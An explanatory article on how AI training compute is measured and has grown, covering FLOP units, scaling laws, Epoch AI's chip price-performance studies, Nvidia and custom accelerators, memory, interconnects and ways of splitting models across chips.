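# Hardware availability as a driver of AI progress in the 2020s

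## Compute and the quantities used to measure it

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the amount of calculation that computers do, or could do, to build and run AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, developers of leading language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have multiplied the compute behind their largest models by about five every year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. Chip designers contributed by building processors specialised for AI, and engineers contributed by joining many thousands of those processors into one machine. But most of the growth came from higher spending, as the cost of a training run rose about 3.5-fold a year.

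Epoch AI, a research group, keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. A large share of the published figures on AI hardware come from it, and some of those figures agree partly because they share inputs.

### Why more calculation gives better models

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in that series. During training, a language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next one. After every batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly towards values that would have predicted better. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations. The compute needed for training therefore grows with the number of parameters times the number of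 tokens, so a developer with more compute can train a bigger network, use more text, or both.

Scaling laws describe how a model improves with more compute. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), reported that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a power law as model size, data and compute increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C⁻ᵅ, where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is usually small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times the compute. A 2022 refinement known as Chinchilla, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) summarises, prescribes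 how model size and data should grow together on a fixed budget. These laws are empirical and their slope differs from one training set-up to another, but developers still plan with them. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws on small and medium budgets, tested the predictions at ten times the compute, and then used the laws to configure a run at a hundred times the compute.

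*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its loss, from its capabilities. Performance improves smoothly, but the capabilities that come with it may appear abruptly, which matters for forecasting. The paper describes how money becomes performance using two functions. Hardware price-performance turns an investment *i* into a compute budget, *b* = f_h(*i*), and algorithmic efficiency turns that budget into performance, *p* = f_a(*b*). Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

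Forecasters have concentrated on the hardware half of that chain, especially since OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and compute", largely because they can measure it. Ideas have no unit of measurement, and the number of words in a dataset doesn't show how good the text is. A chip has a published speed, price and power draw, and listed companies have to report what they spend. However, Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are also a hard engineering problem, so a developer can own many chips and still produce a weak model.

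### Operations, speeds and number formats

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Multiplying that speed by time gives the amount of compute. Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which causes confusion. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) uses the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as its example. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, an H100 can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

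Nvidia's H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are also accelerators. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors.

That peak of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. Halving the bits per number lowers precision but roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. At 8 bits, the H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, based on the conversion factors in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. Some of the growth in advertised speed therefore comes from lower precision, and a speed quoted without its format can mislead by a factor of two or more. For records of training compute, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts every operation as one, whatever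 the format, but when comparing value for money, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits.

Real workloads never reach a chip's peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, and it is typically 30 to 50% for large training runs.

Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The older Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.3. The unit is calculated from specification sheets and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents, on an index that includes memory and communication,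 grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Counts in H100-equivalents therefore now considerably understate the growth in capacity for that kind of work.

### Two identities

Most estimates of AI compute rest on one of two multiplications. For a single model:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

An H100 chip has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fourteen times as much.

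Because the terms multiply, their growth factors do too. A developer that uses twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, for 1.2 times as long, raises its training compute 3.6-fold, and less than half of that rise (on a logarithmic scale) comes from faster chips. Errors also multiply. An outsider who assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure was 30% overestimates training compute by a third.

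For a buyer of hardware:

**Compute bought = budget × price-performance**

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 on average in 2025. At a rounded price of $25,000 and the peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A billion dollars buys 40,000 chips, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, excluding the cost of servers, networks and buildings.

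The billion dollars buys computing speed, and the chips can still be used after a training run ends. If chips last four years, the 100-day run above used about 7% of the life of 10,000 chips that cost $250 million, or about $17 million of hardware. A newspaper might report either $250 million or $17 million as the cost of the model.

The budget identity also fits observed growth rates reasonably well. Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres. At the largest cloud companies it has been growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and price-performance has improved about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of the factor by which computing power sold has grown each year since 2024. The match is partly luck, since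 the periods differ and capital expenditure includes buildings, but it suggests that spending contributed somewhat more than better chips did.

### Training, experiments and inference

The same chips can run training, experiments and inference. Training compute is the FLOP that went into one finished model. Epoch AI counts the long first phase of training on general data and the training of any existing model the developer built on, but records later fine-tuning separately. Experiment compute is the compute a laboratory uses for all its other research runs, including trials of new methods, small runs to fit a scaling law, and large runs that failed. Inference is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks.

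Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the figure for training, but it continues for as long as people use the model. Models also do better on many tasks when they work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* argues that when the compute budget includes inference, developers should train a model on more data than the Chinchilla recipe prescribes for its size.

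A company can move chips between these jobs, so its total compute and its largest training run may grow at different rates. The company using a chip also may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google owns a great deal and rents part of it out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore describes estimates of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference separately from estimates of what they own.

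### Growth rates, stocks and flows

Authors express growth in compute as an annual multiplier, a doubling time, or the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained each year. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*, and it gains log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude per year. For *g* = 5, the doubling time is 5.2 months and the annual gain is 0.7 orders of magnitude. Orders of magnitude are convenient because successive gains can be added instead of multiplied.

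| Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years | Epoch AI's estimate for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125-fold | Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 |
| 3.3 | 7 months | 0.52 | 390-fold | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, from 2022 to 2025 |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 98-fold | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 |
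| 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 7-fold | Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 |

Growth rates that look similar produce very different results within a few years. If two quantities start out equal and one grows fivefold each year while the other grows 2.5-fold, the first will be 32 times as large as the second after five years.

Growth rates for compute also depend on whether they measure a stock or a flow. A stock is the total in place at a given moment, such as all the AI chips installed in the world, and a flow is the amount added over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. Published growth rates mix the two. Epoch AI announced that "total available computing capacity", which sounds like a stock, had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow.

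Measured in computing power, sales of AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. If they had grown at a constant rate for long enough, stock and flow would grow at the same pace, and confusing the two would do no harm. But after a surge in sales, the stock takes time to catch up. If yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5, for example, the stock is the running total of 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so in the third year sales grow 2.5-fold and the stock 3.1-fold. Something similar happened in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold. A slowdown in sales therefore takes time to affect the stock, which would keep growing for years even if sales went flat.

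Chips also take time to install after they are sold, so cumulative sales exceed the capacity in use. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

### What each kind of evidence observes

Chip specifications give peak speed directly. Price data is less certain, because most of these chips have no list price and analysts have to estimate one from reported deals. Whole-system benchmarks time a machine on a set task, so they include the losses that peak speed leaves out, but they cover only the tasks and machines that people chose to enter.

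Estimates of the compute used in a single training run depend on what the developer discloses. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes how to estimate it either from the hardware and training time or by counting operations based on the model's design and training data. Epoch AI considers the result accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction when disclosure is good, and to within a factor of 31 when the developer discloses almost nothing.

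Sales estimates mostly start from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides reported revenue by an estimated average price to estimate the number of chips sold, which Nvidia has only occasionally disclosed. Data-centre records draw on evidence from buildings, power connections, permits and company statements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data of this kind on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025.

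Company accounts show how much was spent on compute in dollars. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures give the budget term of the second identity, but not how many FLOP the money bought or how much of it went to research. Comparisons between models start from test scores, which are the only data here that measure ability directly.

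## Chip specifications and prices: how much computing a dollar buys

Chip makers publish peak speeds, so anyone who knows a chip's price can calculate how much computing a dollar buys. Over most of the past two decades that amount doubled every two to three years, and since 2023 it seems to have grown somewhat faster. Smaller transistors explain only part of the improvement. Designers also built chips that do little except multiply matrices and that can use much less precise numbers.

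### Why a specialised chip is faster

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, can run any program, and most of its circuitry supports that flexibility. To add two numbers, it must fetch an instruction, decode it, schedule it and load the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the energy of one CPU instruction at 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit integers takes only 0.032 picojoules of that. Heat limits how much energy a chip can use, so energy used for control is not available for arithmetic.

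A GPU omits much of the control circuitry and applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Even so, by Dally's figures, an instruction for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic and about 30 for overhead. Nvidia addressed this by putting more arithmetic into each instruction. Its tensor cores, introduced in the V100 chip, multiply two small matrices with one instruction, which reduces the overhead from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to 22% of it, or 16% with 8-bit integers.

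Matrix multiplication suits this treatment because it uses every input many times. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds but only 32 input numbers. Multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes about 2.1 million multiply-adds and 32,768 inputs, so each input is used in 128 multiply-adds. This reuse saves a lot of energy, because moving a number can take far more energy than calculating with it. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, reading it from a small memory on the chip takes 5, and multiplying it takes 3.7.

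Google's TPU, which the company developed in 2015, reuses data by passing it through a systolic array, a grid of simple multipliers. In a common arrangement, each cell of the grid holds one of the network's parameters. Inputs enter at one side and move one cell per clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its parameter, adds the result to a running sum, and passes the sum to the next cell. The chip therefore reads an input once, uses it across a whole row, and writes only finished sums back to memory. This design speeds up only matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

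The remaining gain comes from using shorter numbers. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, which is more than neural networks need. In Dally's figures, a circuit that multiplies 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up 7,700 square micrometres, compared with 1,640 for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 282 for 8-bit integers. Multipliers shrink this quickly because they combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Adders, wires and memory shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, so halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed rather than quadrupling it.

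A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. One way to cope with this is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that the sixteen values cover only that group's range.

### Transistors, design and precision

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations per second when running a neural network, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, the first of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which performs 20,000 trillion.

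| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip area | none | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | about 5,000× |

The sparsity factor is the most doubtful of these because it applies only if a developer has set two of every four parameters to zero, which lets the chip skip them. Without it, the H100's speed is 2,000 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI uses this kind of figure in its studies.

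How much of the speedup is credited to chip design and how much to lower precision depends partly on the method of accounting. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to tensor cores makes the H100 about 7 times as fast with a 19-bit format, about 15 times with 16 bits, and about 30 times with 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore doubled the speed, while most of the first factor of seven came from the tensor cores. Dally credits number formats with much more of the gain. The two changes arrived in the same designs and depend on each other, so there is no single correct split.

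*Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, attributes only a factor of 2.5 of the thousandfold gain to the move from "28-nanometre" to "5-nanometre" manufacturing. That figure understates the contribution of smaller transistors to AI. In Epoch AI's 2023 sample, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, or grew about elevenfold in a decade. Tensor cores are built from those extra transistors, and Nvidia's designers would have had far less room for them if manufacturing had not improved after 2012. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in crediting design.

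Dally's second column is a better guide to the future. It shows a fivefold rise in speed from the H100 to the B200. Changes in number format doubled the speed, a second piece of silicon in the package doubled it again, and manufacturing contributed a factor of 1.2. New instructions and sparsity contributed nothing. For the same area of silicon at the same precision, the B200 is only about a fifth faster than the H100.

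Number formats cannot shrink much further either. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. Dally was more hopeful in 2024. He expected sparsity, number formats and data movement together to improve hardware efficiency another tenfold, but gave no date.

### Studies based on specification sheets

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, most of them for ordinary computers. It divided each chip's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and at least one of them used nine data points.

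Speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that AI researchers had used for well-known models, and every 2.95 years among the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in the month of their release. Epoch AI suspected that the AI figure was faster partly because laboratories had chosen better chips over time, rather than because the hardware itself had improved faster, and settled on an estimate of about 2.5 years.

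The 2023 study narrowed the sample to 47 accelerators that researchers had used in AI experiments since 2010. Speed at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.3 years, and speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the 33 chips with usable prices. Google did not sell TPUs, so Epoch AI estimated their price from the rental price in Google's cloud, assuming a 40% profit margin.

On top of that trend, switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores made a chip roughly ten times as fast by the study's headline estimate, or eight times as fast on average when comparing the two speeds of the same chip. Only eight chips in the sample had a 16-bit figure, so both estimates are imprecise. An eightfold speedup equals three doublings, or about seven years of the ordinary trend, but a developer can make the switch only once.

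Studies that count only 32-bit speed miss this gain and can rank chips wrongly. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar in the 2023 sample. Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much speed per dollar with the 4-bit numbers that some AI work uses. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a public chart, still uses 32-bit speed for consistency, with a note that newer GPUs are often faster in less precise formats.

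Epoch AI has since turned its sample into a public database, which launched with just over 100 accelerators and now covers more than 180. At launch, raw speed had grown about 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, and the leading chips had become 30% more cost-effective each year. With tensor cores and shorter formats included, speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Almost all of the difference between the 20% and 60% rates comes from what is counted as an operation.

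| Epoch AI's sample | Measure | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.46 years | 33% |
| 26 of them used for AI | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.07 years | 40% |
| 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.95 years | 26% |
| 33 AI accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.1 years | 39% |
| Leading chips in the first database | Cost-effectiveness | 2.6 years | 30% |
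| 24 chips sold in 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar, weighted by spending | 1.7 years | 49% |

### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If speed kept pace with transistors, it would grow 41% a year. Most of the estimates above are slightly lower.

Huang's law is a much stronger claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2018 Huang remarked that Nvidia's GPUs were 25 times as fast as five years earlier, which is growth of 90% a year, or a doubling every 13 months. Journalists turned the remark into a law but weakened it. The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* quotes a version from a 2020 newspaper column, which says that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". Growth of 42% a year would satisfy that version but fall far short of the rate Huang described.

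Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs found that the original version of Huang's law greatly overstated the rate of improvement. This was almost inevitable, because the study measured 32-bit performance, which excludes the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats that Huang counts. Nvidia's own figures, which include those gains, do support the original claim, since they show a thousandfold improvement in ten years, or a doubling every year. Without the 16-fold gain from number formats and the twofold gain from sparsity, the improvement is about 31-fold, or a doubling every two years. Huang's law therefore describes roughly the pace of Moore's law plus gains from changes that designers could make only once or twice.

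Huang's law also leaves out price. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, so the same budget bought about one-sixth as many chips.

### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

A specification study gives a chip that sold a thousand units the same weight as one that sold a million. In 2026 Epoch AI avoided this by combining its price estimates with its estimates of sales for 24 chips, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025. For each quarter it calculated:

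**Performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

Both sums cover all the chips sold in the quarter. "Performance" is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and Epoch AI adjusts spending for inflation. A line fitted to the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

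Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. On average, chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

Units times price equals spending, so the formula amounts to an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of the money. Epoch AI published both quantities, which makes the result easy to check. If an H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1, and spending is in billions of dollars, the first quarter of 2023 consists of the A100, the H100 and a group of other chips:

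(0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) ÷ 3.78 = 0.92

The last quarter of 2025 consists of the H100, the Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300, Amazon's Trainium2, Google's TPU v6e and the others:

(1.00 × 0.61 + 1.76 × 15.51 + 2.33 × 32.03 + 4.38 × 1.34 + 5.88 × 1.63 + 2.42 × 9.00) ÷ 60.12 = 2.32

That is a 2.5-fold rise over eleven quarters, or about 40% a year, clearly less than 49%. Refitting all twelve quarters reproduces the 49%, so both figures are correct. The fitted line rises threefold, from 0.71 to 2.14, because a long flat stretch followed by a late jump makes it steeper. The actual value for the first quarter is well above the line. "Other" chips, which include most TPUs, were good value and made up almost a third of spending in that quarter, and then a rush to buy H100s pulled the average down. The endpoints alone give 48% a year if the period starts one quarter later.

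The estimated growth rate is not very reliable, because leaving out one quarter changes it from 40 to 48%. The period contains only one change of chip generation, and an exponential curve fits a single step poorly. The step was nearly complete by the end of the period, with performance per dollar rising just 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold over those nine years, which also works out to 49% a year. The higher rate in the 2026 study is therefore probably due more to counting tensor cores than to any recent acceleration.

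Prices are another source of error. Epoch AI calculated its interval by bootstrap resampling, refitting the line to many random redraws of the data. The interval would not reflect a price error that affects many quarters at once, because the error would remain in every redraw. Epoch AI estimates the average H100 price in 2023 at $27,000 to $35,000 and the price of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. Using the lowest H100 price for the first quarter and the highest GB300 price for the last reduces the endpoint growth rate from 40% to about 34%. Using the highest H100 price and the lowest GB300 price raises it to about 48%.

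The H100's price is uncertain. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, excluding China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that sales of that generation came to about $126 billion, which would put the price closer to $30,000.

### Nvidia's chips and custom chips

The best value in the 2026 study came from chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres.

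| Chip | Estimated price to its owner | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 (2025) | $26,000 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | 5.88 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on the TPU v6e buys more than three times as much computing as a dollar spent on the GB200. But the GB200 figure is the market price that customers pay Nvidia, whose gross margin is around 75%. The TPU figure is what Google pays its manufacturing partner, Broadcom, whose margin on TPUs is probably nearer 60%, and the Trainium2 estimate is likewise Amazon's own cost. An outside company couldn't have bought the TPU v6e or Trainium2 at these prices, and cloud customers pay a rent that includes a further margin.

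Manufacturing costs allow a fairer comparison of the hardware than prices do. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that a B200, the GPU in the GB200, costs about $6,400. Google pays a little over twice the manufacturing cost for its chips, while Nvidia's customers pay five or six times. Without these mark-ups, the TPU's lead in computing per dollar falls from more than 3 times to between 1.3 and 1.6 times, so most of the lead comes from Nvidia's higher mark-up.

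Google's advantage is real, because a company that designs its own chips keeps that money, but it isn't permanent. Google's next large chip, the TPU v7, costs the company about $12,000 and is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. It offers around 5 times the H100's performance per dollar, slightly less than the v6e. One research firm estimates a price of $8,000, which would put the v7 well ahead of the v6e.

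Estimates for TPUs are less certain than those for Nvidia's chips because Google does not disclose how many of each version it buys. When Epoch AI revised its model to assume that newer versions entered production faster, its estimate of TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of their cost rose by less than 3%. This increased the estimated computing capacity per dollar by about a third.

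The low prices used for Trainium2 and the TPU v6e have little effect on the growth rate, because these chips accounted for only 5% of spending and 11% of performance in the last quarter of 2025. Repeating the endpoint calculation with only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists by name gives 46% a year, compared with 40% for all chips. The Nvidia figure is higher because custom chips had already raised the overall average in early 2023.

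### What the measure leaves out

All these studies use peak speed, which real workloads never reach. Their growth rates probably overstate the growth in real speed, because newer chips are likely to reach a smaller share of their peak than older ones did. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so chips spend more of their time waiting for data.

The 49% figure can also understate improvement. Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. It generates text up to 1.9 times as fast with one common model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a blog post by the investor Wing VC. The 2026 study treats the two chips as one, with the H100's specifications, so the 49% leaves out this gain.

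Multiplying speed by bits also keeps a manufacturer's advertised 4-bit speeds from inflating the trend, because a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. A developer who can use the shorter numbers still gets twice as many operations for the same money, so the measure understates progress for that developer. For someone who must stay at 16 bits, a chip that is fastest at 4 bits may be worth less than its score.

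Blackwell's jump in performance per dollar came partly from pricing. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100 for about 1.4 times the H100's 2025 price. Dally attributes most of the performance gain to a second piece of silicon. Performance per dollar would have risen much less if Nvidia had doubled the price along with the silicon.

Chips also need servers, which add to the price. One estimate of component costs puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server about 38% above that of its GPUs alone. A rack of 72 GB200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, compared with about $37,000 for the GPU by itself. The premium is broadly similar for both generations, so it hardly changes the growth rate, but a complete GB200 rack provides 16 to 24% less computing per dollar than the GPUs alone.

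## Benchmarks of systems with many chips: packaging, memory and interconnects

Buyers pay extra for complete racks because no single chip can train or run a leading AI model. Lithography limits the size of a silicon die, and a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Engineers therefore join dies into chips, chips into racks, and racks into clusters. The share of the advertised peak speed that a developer gets depends on how fast those parts exchange data. That share is fairly steady in training, but it varies so much in text generation that peak speed is a poor guide to actual performance.

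Much of the growth in training compute depends on the links between chips. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of that growth to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to faster chips.

### From the die to the data centre

The machines that print circuits on silicon can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at a time. The H100's die nearly fills this area, at 814 square millimetres. Blackwell GPUs exceed this limit by putting two dies of about that size side by side in one package, which accounts for the doubling of area in Dally's comparison. The link between the dies carries about 10 terabytes (TB) per second, slightly more than the GPU can read from its main memory, so software can treat the pair as one chip.

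Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as their main memory. Manufacturers stack up to a dozen thin memory dies and run vertical wires through them, which gives each stack far more connections than an ordinary memory chip has. A circuit board cannot carry that many wires, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, uses a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and then mounts the interposer on a conventional base. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM that delivers 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, and a GB300 has 288 GB that delivers 8 TB per second. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, and both HBM and packaging have been in short supply.

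Even the 288 GB of memory in a GB300 is too little for a large model. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that appears in many benchmarks, has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the number of parameters used for each token at 37 billion. Memory still has to hold all 671 billion, which fill 671 GB at one byte each, more than two GB300s can store. Training needs far more memory, because common methods also store a correction and several running averages for every parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. That comes to 10.7 TB, or 38 GB300s, before counting intermediate results.

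Nvidia's standard H100 server linked eight GPUs through NVLink, the company's fast interconnect, while its Blackwell racks link 72. Copper cables carry signals at NVLink speeds over only a metre or two, so all 72 GPUs must be in the same rack. Vera Rubin, the next generation, keeps the 72-GPU rack and doubles NVLink's speed to 3.6 TB per second for each GPU.

Google instead wires each TPU to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, with optical switches between blocks of the grid. A pod can contain 9,216 TPU v7 (Ironwood) chips. Data sent to a distant chip has to pass through many others, whereas NVLink's switches connect any two GPUs in a rack directly. But the grid connects far more chips than a rack holds.

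Beyond the rack or the pod, data travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two common kinds of data-centre network. For a GB300, each step outward is slower:

| Link | What it joins | Data rate per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die-to-die link | Two dies in one GPU | 10 TB per second |
| Memory interface | GPU and its HBM | 8 TB per second |
| NVLink | 72 GPUs in a rack | 1.8 TB per second |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet | Racks in a data centre | 0.2 TB per second |

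The figures for links between processors count both directions, so a GPU can send at half the stated rate.

The American company Cerebras avoids most of these steps by leaving the silicon wafer whole. TSMC normally prints many dies on a wafer and cuts them apart, but for Cerebras it adds wiring across the gaps where it would otherwise cut. The resulting WSE-3 chip measures 46,225 square millimetres, 57 times as much as an H100's die. Every wafer has flaws, so the chip includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones. Its memory sits on the wafer and delivers 21,000 TB per second by Cerebras's figures, about 2,600 times the rate of a GB300's HBM. However, on-chip memory takes up much more silicon per bit than HBM, and the whole wafer holds only 44 GB, so DeepSeek-V3 would need 16 wafers.

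### Dividing a model among chips

Developers split training across chips in three main ways, which differ in what the chips have to send each other.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch of text. At the end of each step, the groups average their corrections so all copies stay identical. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each group processed.

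Tensor parallelism splits every matrix in the model across several chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips must then combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They usually do this four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for every piece of text. Eight GB300s sharing this model at 40% of their 16-bit peak need about 0.43 seconds to do the calculations for 8,192 tokens. The exchanges take about 0.08 seconds over NVLink, but 0.75 seconds over the data-centre network. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a rack or a pod.

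Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a consecutive run of layers, called a stage. Only the output of a stage's last layer has to move to the next stage, which takes about a thousandth of a second in the same example, even on the slow network. Later stages sit idle at the start while they wait for the first results, and earlier stages sit idle at the end. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1). For eight stages, that is 18% with 32 pieces and 47% with eight.

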